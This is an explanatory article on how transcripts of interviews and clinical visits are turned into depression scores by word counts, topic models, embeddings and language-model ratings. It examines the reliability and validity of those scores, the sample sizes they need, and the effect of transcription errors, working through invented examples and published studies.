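# Automated Transcript Analysis as a Mental-Health Measure: Reliability, Validity and Sample Size

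## How a transcript becomes a score, and what the score is checked against

Automated transcript analysis turns a written record of what a person said into numbers. In mental health research, the record is usually of an interview, a therapy session or a doctor's visit, transcribed by a typist or speech-recognition software. Some of the numbers are simple counts, such as how many words the person spoke or how often they said "I". Others come from large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can process a whole conversation and return a depression rating. A *language score* is any such number offered as a sign of the speaker's mental state, and a *feature* is any measured property of the transcript that goes into the score.

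Automated transcript analysis is appealing because depression has no blood test and patients tire of questionnaires. Recorded consultations are also increasingly common now that software drafts doctors' notes, as Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) write in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*. But a program can produce a score from any text, so the score's value as a measure of mental health depends on how the program calculates it and what researchers compare it with.

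### One answer, scored four ways

Suppose an interviewer asks a man how he has been over the past two weeks, and he gives this (invented) answer:

> "I am not sad. Work is fine, and I see my friends most weekends. My older sister thinks otherwise. On Sunday she told me, 'You seem miserable, you never laugh any more.' I was low last winter, no question, but it passed. What really bothers me now is sleep. I wake at four most nights and lie there until the alarm goes off, so I am tired at work and go to bed at nine."

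A human listener would gather that he denies feeling low at the moment, that he sleeps badly, and that his sister worries about him.

The oldest method still in wide use counts words from fixed lists. The standard program, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), reports the percentage of a text's words that appear on each list. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0%. A made-up sadness list might have five words: *sad, miserable, low, lonely, cry*. Three of the answer's 75 words are on that list, so its *lexicon score* for sadness is 3/75, or 4%.

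All three matches are misleading. He used "sad" to deny being sad, "miserable" is his sister's word, and "low" refers to last winter. His one real complaint, waking at four, adds nothing to the score because none of the words he used for it are on the list.

LIWC's own lists are far longer, but they still produce errors of this kind. Hunter and Grant (2025), in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, report that the current version, LIWC-22, cannot distinguish some negated expressions ("not happy") from plain ones, misses a denial that comes earlier in the sentence ("I don't think I am upset"), and does not identify whose view a word expresses. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Right Words*, had three judges review 1,000 matches from an older LIWC emotion list in Facebook posts. The judges accepted 70.4% of them as real signs of the emotion. Of 100 rejected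 matches, 16 were negations and 38 were words used in another sense, like "living" in a music video. The judges were also lenient, accepting "Happy New Year" as positive emotion. An earlier check on messages from a breast cancer support group, which Schwartz and colleagues cite, found that only 31% of LIWC's matches conveyed the emotion, although the program caught 88% of the emotion words present. McDonnell, Owen and Bantum (2020), in *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors*, ran newer versions of LIWC on the same messages. The longer 2007 and 2015 lists caught more of the emotion that human coders had marked than the 2001 list did, but also produced more false matches.

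LIWC's developers call it "a relatively crude instrument". They argue that errors average out in longer texts, because someone who is "mad for" a lover will also use other happy words and few angry ones. They advise some scepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words. Their argument is fair for random errors, but it helps much less when a man spends ten minutes describing his wife's depression, because those errors all shift his score in the same direction.

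The same arithmetic works for function words, the short grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. The answer contains nine first-person singular pronouns, a rate of 12%. Negation hardly matters here, since "I am not sad" has as much "I" in it as "I am sad". Interpreting the rate requires a baseline. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Harnessing Insights from Language Use Research in Counseling and Psychotherapy* (2020) gives the example of a short therapy answer in which such pronouns make up 16.4% of the words, compared with an average of 8.7%. The comparison is less reliable when the two kinds of text differ, because anyone answering a question about themselves will say "I" a lot.

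Total word count is an even cruder measure. It is one of the few LIWC outputs given as a raw number rather than a percentage. The count here is 75. It ignores meaning, so negation can't distort it. Quotation inflates it slightly, because eight of the 75 words are the sister's.

### Topics and embeddings

A topic model builds its own word lists from a collection of transcripts. The classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats every transcript as a mixture of themes and every theme as a set of probabilities over words. The chance that a word drawn from transcript *d* is the word *w* is then

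$$P(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\phi_{kw}$$

where $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of theme *k* in the transcript and $\phi_{kw}$ is the probability of the word under that theme. The software begins with a guess and adjusts both sets of numbers until they account well for which words turn up together. "Wake", "nights", "bed" and "tired" often occur in the same transcripts, so they end up in one theme, and a researcher who looks at its most probable words will probably name it "sleep". For the answer above a model might give 45% sleep, 30% family and friends, 20% work and 5% everything else (these figures are as imaginary as the man). The *topic prevalence* of sleep is then 0.45.

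So the topic model detects the complaint that the sadness list missed. But it would give much the same figure if he had said that he no longer wakes at four, because the method ignores word order and researchers commonly delete "not" and other very frequent words first. The model also includes his sister's remark when it calculates the mixture of topics.

Newer topic models start from *text embeddings*. An embedding is a long list of numbers that gives a text a position in a space of meanings. A neural network learns these positions by predicting missing words from the words around them, over enormous collections of text, with the result that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual yardstick of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers *a* and *b*:

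$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues explain in *From prediction to measurement* that "sad" lies nearer to "unhappy" than to "happy", and that no single number in the list means anything by itself. Modern embeddings also take account of context, so "low" has a different embedding in "low last winter" than in "low prices".

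In *Interpretable Topic Modeling of Spontaneous Speech in Depression Using Large Language Models*, Cortal, Guessoum and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to group spoken answers in French, Italian, Chinese and Spanish, then had a language model describe each group. These descriptions are much more specific than a list of keywords (for example, "hopelessness related to job loss" instead of "work"). This method also assigns each answer to one group, whereas the older method would have divided it among several themes.

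Embeddings still handle negation poorly. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about grant funding had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one raised it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embeddings fail a simple negation test. "I am sad" and "I am not sad" may therefore have nearly the same embedding.

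### Learned weights and direct ratings

An embedding is not yet a score. To get one, researchers collect transcripts from people whose questionnaire totals they know and fit a *supervised model*, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_px_p$$

The *x*'s are features, either LIWC percentages or the numbers in an embedding. Fitting means finding the weights *w* that bring the predicted totals $\hat{y}$ closest to the real ones, usually by minimizing the sum of squared differences. When the outcome is yes or no, logistic regression converts the same sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-\hat{y}})$. A model with many weights can also fit patterns that arose by chance, so researchers check it on transcripts that were not used in the fitting.

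Chen and colleagues built three such models on 1,108 recorded primary care visits. One used LIWC percentages. For another, they split each transcript into chunks of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), averaged the chunks' embeddings and fitted logistic regression to the result. For the third, they *fine-tuned* a language model, meaning they also adjusted the network's internal weights. All three used automatic transcripts, so transcription errors affect the scores. On the 92 visits that also had manual transcripts, the software got 45% of words wrong by the standard count, though the team thinks this overstates the problem, partly because the manual transcripts had placeholders in place of names.

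A *language-model rating* needs no fitting. The researcher gives a large language model the transcript and asks for a number. The instruction can be very short. The one in *DepressLLM* (2025) describes the transcript as someone talking about happiness and distress, requests a total score on a depression questionnaire, and includes the line "Respond with only the score as an integer."

Take one question from that questionnaire: how often, over the last two weeks, has the person felt down, depressed or hopeless? The permitted answers run from 0 (not at all) through 1 (several days) and 2 (more than half the days) to 3 (nearly every day). A language model attaches a probability to each possible answer. Say that for the invented man these are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. One scoring rule takes the likeliest answer, which is 0. Another takes the average weighted by probability:

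$$0(0.60) + 1(0.30) + 2(0.08) + 3(0.02) = 0.52$$

A rating's *configuration* consists of the model, the instruction, the answer format, the scoring rule and the software that runs them. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) shows that the rating depends heavily on this configuration.

Of the four methods, this one has the best chance of handling "I am not sad" and the sister's remark as a person would, but it can still make mistakes. Clinicians who reviewed the output of *DepressionAgent* (2026), a system that uses sound and video as well as words, found that it occasionally mistook a description of somebody else's depression for the speaker's own disclosure and could mistake the lyrics of background music for speech. The language models in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) found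 the relevant symptoms in people's life stories but placed them at the wrong time, so "low last winter" could well raise a rating meant to cover two weeks.

If a speaker never mentions his appetite, any rating of it from the transcript is a guess. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a study of people at high risk of schizophrenia, the model tended to rate symptoms too low when an open-ended interview contained no report of them.

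### Where these methods came from

Computer programs for this purpose existed by the 1960s, when the General Inquirer appeared. Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010), in *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, object that users could not see how such programs weighted words, and credit the first transparent method to Walter Weintraub, a physician who spent a decade counting pronouns and articles by hand in political speeches and medical interviews. LIWC grew out of research on expressive writing. The psychologist James Pennebaker and his team had volunteers do writing exercises, then sorted the words into categories to find out which patterns went with better health afterwards. The first version dates from the early 1990s. Its dictionary grew from about 2,300 entries in 2001 to over 12,000 in LIWC-22. LIWC helped make frequent use of "I" the best-known verbal sign of depression, though the link is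 small. Supervised models followed as large collections of text became available, first using word counts as features and later embeddings. Language-model ratings are the newest method and already common, no doubt partly because they need no training data.

### The clinical measures

Researchers judge a language score by comparing it with a *criterion measure*, a clinical measure of the same condition. The cheapest is a self-report questionnaire. On the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each symptom scores 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about thoughts of death and self-harm, so its maximum is 24. The usual screening threshold on both is a total of 10 or more. The man in the example might give himself 2 for sleep, 2 for tiredness and 0 for the rest, for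 a total of 4, well below the threshold.

A trained interviewer scores a clinician rating scale, such as the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale. The model in the schizophrenia-risk study had to reproduce scores on that scale. In a structured diagnostic interview, the clinician asks set questions that follow the official criteria for a disorder, then either diagnoses it or does not.

Each of these can be wrong about the patient. People misremember the past two weeks, and some hide symptoms because of stigma. Clinicians also disagree with each other. Lin recalls a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed about the same videotaped interviews. Psychiatry introduced explicit criteria and structured interviews after findings like that, but Cortal and colleagues still describe agreement between clinicians as variable and modest. In ordinary practice, where clinicians don't work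 through a fixed set of questions, primary care doctors recognise depression in only about half of the patients who have it, according to an estimate cited by Chen and colleagues.

Error in the criterion limits how strongly any language score can correlate with it. In classical test theory, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{r_s r_c}$, where $r_s$ and $r_c$ are the reliabilities of the score and the criterion. If both reliabilities are 0.8, even a true correlation of 1 between the score and a depression questionnaire would be observed as 0.8. Because both measures contain error, researchers cannot tell from a disagreement alone which one is wrong.

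### The statistical terms, on 100 patients

*Reliability* is the degree to which a score stays the same when the person has not changed. A common measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people. *Validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the condition it is meant to measure. Shoe size, for example, is reliable but is not a valid measure of depression. *Correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It does not measure whether the numbers match, so a score that is five points too high for everyone can still correlate perfectly with the PHQ-9.

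The remaining terms are easier with actual people. Besides their three fitted models, Chen and colleagues tried a language model, GPT-OSS, with the instruction to act as an experienced psychiatrist and estimate each patient's risk of depression. It did best of the four. Scaled down to 100 patients, its results come out roughly like this:

| | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | PHQ-9 below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
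| Model flags the patient | 17 | 25 | 42 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 6 | 52 | 58 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The *threshold* is the lowest score at which the model flags a patient. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases that it flags, here 17 of 23, or 74%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 52 of 77, or about two in three. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Of the 42 patients whom the model flags, only 17 score 10 or more on the questionnaire, so most of the flags are wrong. These figures may make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because the team picked the threshold that worked best on these same visits.

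The *AUC* (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-OSS reached 0.77, and the much simpler LIWC model reached 0.74.

Since the AUC depends only on how a score ranks people, it does not measure *calibration*, which is how closely predicted levels or risks match the observed ones. If a well-calibrated model puts a group of patients at 30% risk, about 30 in every 100 of them should turn out to have the condition. Lin compares a badly calibrated rater to a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero. In Lin's example, two language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80 in their typical configurations. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and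 miss one.

### Prediction and measurement

A score can do well on all of these statistics without measuring depression. A *prediction* is an estimate of another number and can use any information that improves the estimate, whereas a *measurement* has to vary because the condition varies. Plank and colleagues take this definition of measurement from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, for whom a test is valid if the condition exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. They give the example of a depression questionnaire with an extra item for the respondent's gender. The item would improve the prediction of who has a diagnosis because depression is more common among women, but nobody would claim that it measures how depressed anyone is.

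A supervised model can pick up items like that without anyone noticing. Age, income and education all leave traces in how people talk and are all related to depression, so the model can learn to use those traces to predict it. In the primary care recordings, GPT-OSS reached an AUC of 0.74 from the patients' words alone, and the same AUC from the words of the doctors and other staff alone. The staff were presumably responding to something in the patient, so the signal may well be real and might be useful to a screening service. But a score from the doctor's side of the conversation reflects what the doctor noticed and chose to ask about.

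One proposed remedy, Contextualized Construct Representation, requires no training on patients. Researchers embed the items of an established questionnaire, average them, and score a text by its similarity to that average. The link to depression then comes from the wording of the items rather than from whatever happened to predict the totals in one sample. Plank and colleagues favour the approach but list its risks: text may score high because it sounds like a questionnaire, the method may miss slang and euphemism, and the embeddings carry biases that could, for example, place a text closer to statements about depression because it discloses female gender. Embeddings also have trouble with the word "not".

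A good prediction may be enough for a clinic to decide whom to invite for a proper assessment. Following one patient through treatment is harder, because a score that relies on education or gender can distinguish fairly well between people with and without a condition but barely change as the patient recovers.

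## Reliability of word counts and topics

LIWC gives identical percentages each time it runs on the same transcript, but a transcript is only a sample of how someone talks. If the man with the sleep trouble had been interviewed two days later, he would have phrased things differently, and his rate of "I" words might have been 8% instead of 12% with no change in his health. A word count is a reliable measure of a person only if this kind of variation within a person is small compared with the differences between people.

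Such differences have four main sources. A short recording may contain too few words for a stable percentage. People talk differently from day to day, and also from one question or task to another. Human transcribers and transcription software get some words wrong. Each source needs its own remedy. For example, a longer interview won't make up for an unusual day, and ten interviews won't help if the software drops the same word every time.

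### How many words a count needs

Suppose that, over months of talking, 6% of a woman's words are first-person singular pronouns. If a transcript of *n* words is like *n* random draws from her usual speech, the typical gap between the transcript's rate and her long-run rate is the standard error

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a speaker's true rate of using a word category is *p* = 0.06, the standard error of her measured rate is 1.7 percentage points in 200 words and 0.5 points in 2,000. Her measured rate in a 200-word transcript could easily be 4% or 8%.

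How much that matters depends on how far apart people are. Say their long-run rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Reliability is the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between people, so for 200 words it is

$$\frac{1.5^2}{1.5^2 + 1.68^2} = \frac{2.25}{5.07} \approx 0.44$$

and for 2,000 words it is 0.89. These are upper limits, since they leave out the other three sources of error. The last column of the table shows what the same error does to a correlation with a depression questionnaire.

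| Words in transcript | Counting error (points) | Highest possible reliability | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

The man's 75-word answer is at the top of the table, and many real transcripts are not much longer. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings in which 111 people in Scotland described their daily lives during the Covid lockdown. The recordings lasted one to two minutes and averaged 152 words. On the assumptions above, an "I" count from a transcript of that length has a reliability of at most 0.38.

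Rarer words need more text to measure reliably. If 0.5% of someone's words match a sadness list, a 200-word transcript should contain one match on average, and more than a third of such transcripts will contain none. Speakers with no matches would all score zero for sadness, however much their usual speech differs.

The formula also wrongly assumes that words are independent. Someone telling a story about himself may say "I" in nearly every clause, then talk about his daughter's school for two minutes and hardly say it. The measured rate therefore depends on which part of the conversation is recorded. If this clustering doubles the error variance, 200 words provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the limit falls from 0.44 to 0.29. The drop is smaller for long transcripts, from 0.89 to 0.80 at 2,000 words.

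Tracking one patient is harder still, because both visits contribute error. With 200 words per visit, counting error alone produces differences of up to about 4.7 percentage points in 95% of comparisons, so a fall in a patient's rate of "I" from 9% to 5% during treatment might be only counting error. With 2,000 words per visit, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points.

### What unreliability does to a correlation

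The last column of the table comes from the formula for observed correlations in the previous section. Suppose people's long-run use of "I" correlates at 0.30 with their true level of depression, the "I" count has a reliability of 0.44, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85. A study would then observe

$$0.30 \times \sqrt{0.44 \times 0.85} \approx 0.18$$

The shared variation falls from 9% to about 3%. Longer transcripts would recover most of the loss, but even a perfectly reliable count would reach a correlation of only 0.28, because the questionnaire also contains error.

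Researchers sometimes reverse this calculation and report a corrected correlation, dividing 0.18 by 0.61 to get 0.30. The corrected figure is a reasonable estimate of how strongly the habit of saying "I" is related to depression. But the scores a clinic gets from 200-word transcripts still correlate with depression at 0.18.

Unreliability also distorts comparisons between features, since one feature can seem more closely related to depression than another simply because it is measured more reliably. *Lexical Speech Features of Spontaneous Speech in Older Persons* (Hamrick, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) reported reliabilities of 0.90 for speech rate and 0.19 for the use of "the" when people talked about a person and a place that mattered to them. If both features had a true correlation of 0.30 with depression, researchers using the same questionnaire would observe correlations of 0.26 for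 speech rate and 0.12 for "the", and would probably conclude that only speech rate was worth pursuing.

### What happens when people speak again

Hamrick and colleagues recorded 39 people with an average age of 81, ten of whom had mild cognitive impairment. Each person described three pictures and answered the two open questions. The team correlated each of 16 features across prompts of the same kind. Because each person did all the tasks in one visit and the transcripts were typed by hand, the results mostly reflect text length and the choice of prompt.

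The correlations averaged about 0.65 for the pictures and between 0.50 and 0.61 for the open questions. For pronouns, the averages were 0.67 and 0.57 respectively. These figures are rough because there were only 39 people. The 95% interval around 0.57, for example, runs from about 0.3 to 0.75.

The picture descriptions were more consistent than the answers to the open questions, even though they were much shorter (220 to 290 words on average, compared with more than 500). If counting error were the only factor, the longer answers would have been more consistent. Presumably a picture gives everyone the same things to talk about, while "describe an important person in your life" leads one speaker to talk about a late husband and another about a favourite teacher.

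The task also changed the overall level of some features. People used about three times as many pronouns per word spoken when describing a person as when describing a picture. A correlation doesn't capture shifts like this because it only measures whether the same people score high both times. A clinic that compared a patient's answer to an open question in March with their picture description in June could mistake the shift for a change in the patient.

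A company-funded poster by Spilka, Robin and colleagues, *A psychometric evaluation of digital speech-based markers of negative symptom severity*, reports similar results for 62 inpatients with schizophrenia and related disorders. At each visit the patients described two pictures and answered two journaling prompts. Acoustic, timing and total-word features were the most consistent from one prompt to the next. Speech rate had ICCs of 0.84 to 0.89 for the average of two prompts. An ICC of 0.88 for two picture descriptions corresponds to about 0.79 for one, which is what Hamrick and colleagues found. Some features were much less consistent. The ICC for pause length in the journaling task was 0.33 at admission and 0.73 at discharge.

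Comparing recordings made on different days is a harder test of reliability. A crowdsourced study, *What is the retest reliability of computationally extractable speech and language markers?*, recorded people at four time points as they spoke freely, described pictures and described cartoons. Acoustic features such as pitch were highly reliable, but most features taken from the words were not. The unreliable measures included grammatical complexity, how similar in meaning the parts of a text were, how predictable the wording was to a language model, and how much people said. Reliability stayed low even when people described exactly the same pictures again, so a change of task can't fully explain this.

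Total word count seems to be more reliable within a day than across days. Within one visit, it was among the steadier features in the inpatient study, and it correlated at 0.81 between picture descriptions in the study of older adults. In the crowdsourced study, the amount of speech was unreliable across time points. People may be talkative or quiet for a whole day, which would make recordings from the same afternoon agree more closely than recordings from different weeks. This explanation is only plausible, because the three studies also recruited very different people.

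The crowdsourced study had one encouraging result for language scores. A statistical analysis of how the features varied together found a common factor behind those based on embeddings from BERT, an older language model, and that factor had an ICC of 0.76. Averaging explains how a combination can be steadier than its parts. If *k* measures each have reliability *r* and their errors are independent, the reliability of their average is

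$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

so five features with a reliability of 0.40 each would give a combined score with a reliability of 0.77. Features taken from the same transcript share some of their errors, so the real gain is usually smaller.

Minor, Lundin and colleagues (2023) tested reliability over the longest intervals in *Automated measures of speech content and speech organization in schizophrenia*. They recorded life narratives from people with schizophrenia and compared the first recording with one made six months later (101 people) or a year later (47 people). LIWC categories generally had "fair" reliability. Measures from Coh-Metrix, a program that assesses how cohesive a text is, were fair to good. Psychologists usually call an ICC of roughly 0.40 to 0.59 "fair", but Loweimi and colleagues call anything below 0.50 "poor".

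*Repeatability of Commonly Used Speech and Language Features for Clinical Applications* (Stegmann, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) reported worse results. It tested features from free, widely used software on healthy people, people with the motor neurone disease ALS, and people with suspected frontotemporal dementia. The median ICC ranged from 0.02 to 0.55 across three sets of tasks, and a person's results typically varied by 29% to 79% of their average. These figures cover both acoustic and language features, so acoustic features may not be as stable with every program or group of patients as they were in the crowdsourced study.

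### Error or real change

A low retest figure may mean that the score is noisy or that people really changed between recordings. Depression comes and goes, and a score that stayed the same through an episode and recovery would be useless for following treatment. In the schizophrenia study, six months was long enough for many patients to improve or relapse, so its figures don't show whether the score was noisy or the patients had changed.

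The crowdsourced study is more informative because its researchers also recorded volunteers' emotional and physical state, which accounted for almost none of the variation in reliability. This counts against the idea that changes in mood made the word-based features unstable, although moods may have varied less among these volunteers than among patients.

A measure can also be highly stable without being a good one. *How Reliable Are Multimodal Signals of Conversational State?* (2026) examined people working together remotely on a series of tasks. Vocabulary diversity had an ICC of about 0.04, while average pitch had an ICC of 0.97. When the researchers rescaled each person's data around that person's own average, the ICC for pitch fell to about −0.06. They concluded that no reliable signal remained once they removed the speaker's identity. Part of the drop in ICC follows from the arithmetic,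 because rescaling gives everyone the same average and so removes the stable differences between people that an ICC measures. But the researchers are surely right that the original 0.97 mostly reflects anatomy, since a deep voice stays deep from week to week whether or not the speaker is depressed. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) reports a similar finding from four speech collections.

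To separate noise from change, researchers need several recordings on each of several days, with different prompts and a separate measure of symptoms each day. They can then divide the variation in a score into parts:

$$\sigma^2_{total} = \sigma^2_{person} + \sigma^2_{day} + \sigma^2_{prompt} + \sigma^2_{counting}$$

The day and prompt terms here are individual reactions, such as one man having a bad day or one woman tending to talk about herself when she sees a picture of a kitchen. Suppose the variance of an "I" rate from 1,000 words is 4.56, made up of 2.25 for differences between people, 1.00 for day, 0.75 for prompt and 0.56 for counting error. (The counting figure comes from the counting formula, the figure for people is the earlier assumption, and the other two are invented.) Two recordings with different prompts would correlate at (2.25 + 1.00)/4.56, or 0.71, if made on the same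 day, and at 2.25/4.56, or 0.49, if made on different days. A gap like that would show real day-to-day variation in people's speech. If the daily rates also rose and fell with the daily symptom measure, some of that variation would reflect people's mental state.

Whether day-to-day variation counts as error depends on what the score is meant to measure. A score meant to replace the PHQ-9 should reflect the past two weeks. Two recordings made three days apart should therefore get similar scores, even if the speaker felt fine on Monday and terrible on Thursday, because the two-week periods mostly overlap. A score of momentary mood should differ between those two days.

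In the same example, splitting the recording time across days and prompts makes the measure more reliable. If the man answers only one question on one day, the day and prompt terms remain however long he talks, and reliability can't exceed 2.25/4.00, or 0.56. The average of four 250-word recordings, made on different days with different prompts, has a reliability of 0.69, compared with 0.49 for a single 1,000-word recording.

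The best direct evidence for this in the retest studies comes from acoustics. In *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults*, ICCs generally rose as researchers averaged more recordings from different days. Using different pictures also helped. When people described two different pictures, 5 of the 11 features reached an ICC of 0.75, compared with 3 when they described the same picture twice and 1 when they journaled.

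### Why internal consistency suits word lists poorly

Retesting is slow and expensive, so researchers who develop questionnaires often start with internal consistency, the degree to which the items of a test go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, its standardised form is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

which is the averaging formula from above, with items in place of measures. Nine questionnaire items that correlate at 0.40 on average give an alpha of 0.86. The logic is that every respondent answers every item, so someone who is depressed should score high on most of them.

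A speaker who has called the winter "miserable" has made the point and has little reason to add "sad", "low" and "lonely". The words on a list are partly alternatives to one another, so using one can make another less likely. Correlations between them are therefore close to zero, even when the list as a whole identifies unhappy speakers quite well.

Alpha then depends mostly on the length of the list. With an average correlation of 0.005, a 100-word list has an alpha of 0.33 and a 400-word list has an alpha of 0.67, although the words in the longer list are no more strongly correlated. A low alpha is therefore weak evidence against a category, and a high one may only mean that the list is long. Alpha also doesn't measure whether a person's score would be similar on a different day.

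Splitting each transcript is a better quick check. A researcher can score the odd-numbered and even-numbered sentences separately, correlate the two scores across people, and use the averaging formula with *k* = 2 to estimate the reliability of the full transcript. This estimate includes counting error and some of the clustering that the simple formula ignores. It excludes the effects of the day and the question because both halves come from the same conversation.

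### Topic prevalence

Topic prevalence, a theme's share of a transcript, has all the problems of a word count and some others. Removing function words leaves perhaps 30 of the 75 words in the man's answer. If sleep talk usually makes up 45% of what remains, counting error alone is about 9 percentage points.

The settings of the model matter as well. In the classic method, latent Dirichlet allocation, one standard estimate of a theme's share is

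$$\theta_{dk} = \frac{n_{dk} + a}{N_d + Ka}$$

where $n_{dk}$ is the number of words in the transcript that the model assigns to the theme, $N_d$ is the total number of words left, *K* is the number of themes and *a* is a smoothing constant. Both *K* and *a* are usually the researcher's choice. Smoothing keeps the model from drawing strong conclusions from a handful of words, and it does so by pulling every theme towards an equal share.

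Suppose 14 of the man's 30 words belong to the sleep theme. With 20 themes and *a* = 0.1, his sleep score is 0.44. Raising *a* to 1 lowers it to 0.30, and using 50 themes as well lowers it to 0.19, though his words are the same. The main problem is that scores from short transcripts shrink proportionally more than scores from long ones, which makes quiet patients look more alike than talkative patients do.

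Changing the number of themes also changes what they contain. With 10 themes, "wake" and "tired" may fall in the same theme as "work" and "shift". With 100, sleep may split into separate themes for lying awake and going to bed early. A researcher might label a theme "sleep" in both models, but the two scores would measure different things.

The themes also depend on chance, because the software starts from a random guess, and different guesses can lead to different sets of themes that explain the collection almost equally well. A large collection narrows the possibilities. In a collection of 60 transcripts, one patient who talks for an hour about her dogs may account for almost all of a theme, which would disappear if her transcript were removed. Adding new patients and refitting the model can also change the scores of existing patients, even though their transcripts haven't changed.

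Newer methods that group answers by their embeddings have a similar weakness. If each answer belongs to only one group, as in the method Cortal and colleagues used, a small change in the settings can move an answer near a boundary into another group. For a patient who gave four answers, one such move changes a theme's share of those answers by 25 percentage points.

Researchers can check all this without collecting new data. They can refit the model from many random starts, match themes between runs by the similarity of their word probabilities, and calculate an ICC for each person's prevalence across runs. They can repeat this with a tenth of the transcripts left out, and with more and fewer themes. They should then fix the word probabilities of the themes that recur in these checks and use them to score every new transcript. The scores still need an ordinary retest, with particular attention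 to the interviewer's questions, because asking about sleep can itself raise the sleep score.

### Transcription errors

All of the scores so far assume that the transcript is correct. The usual measure of speech-recognition mistakes is the word error rate,

$$WER = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words in a correct transcript. Three versions of Whisper, a widely used speech-recognition program, had error rates of 8.6% to 10.1% on the Scottish recordings. Those were of one person at a time, speaking at home, and the rates were far below the 45% that Chen and colleagues reported for primary care visits.

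Clinical conversations are hard to transcribe. Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, tested eight speech-recognition systems on 162 phone recordings in Kannada, Hindi or Indian English. Staff made the recordings in busy wards and outpatient rooms at a psychiatric and neurological hospital in India. The team attributes the difficulty to ceiling fans, people talking over each other, and symptoms that affect speech, such as slow speech in depression and invented words in psychosis. Some systems did fairly well on Indian English but failed when people mixed languages or spoke in the vernacular. Accuracy also differed between patients and clinicians and between men and women.

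The word error rate counts every word equally, but a language score depends on particular words. On the Scottish recordings, Whisper dropped 4.1% to 4.6% of the words, especially hesitations such as "erm". If a 2,000-word transcript loses only 90 hesitations, its word count falls by 4.5% and its "I" rate rises slightly, from 6.0% to 6.3%, but a score based on hesitations becomes unusable. Features that depend on sentence boundaries are also at risk. Just and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Kumar and colleagues, found that speech-recognition errors in clinical interviews moved those boundaries and made the language features computed afterwards less reliable.

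Transcription errors affect language-model ratings less predictably. Loweimi and colleagues had three models estimate anxiety and depression from both correct and automatic transcripts. For two of them, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, ratings from the two kinds of transcript correlated at 0.75 to 0.87. Phi-4's anxiety ratings agreed slightly better with a questionnaire when they came from the least accurate transcripts (0.50 compared with 0.47). The team attributes this to Whisper removing "erm", which Phi-4 had treated as a sign of anxiety. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave less consistent ratings when transcripts contained errors. When it rated the same transcripts three times, the ICC between its depression ratings was 0.82 with correct transcripts and 0.38 with the least accurate automatic ones.

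Transcription errors that affect all speakers equally mostly add noise, but speech recognition is less accurate for some groups than for others. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four commercial systems on speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. Average error rates were 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for ChicanX speakers. The choice of system mattered at least as much. Amazon's highest error rate, 13% for ChicanX speakers, was lower than any of the other three systems' rates for Caucasian Americans.

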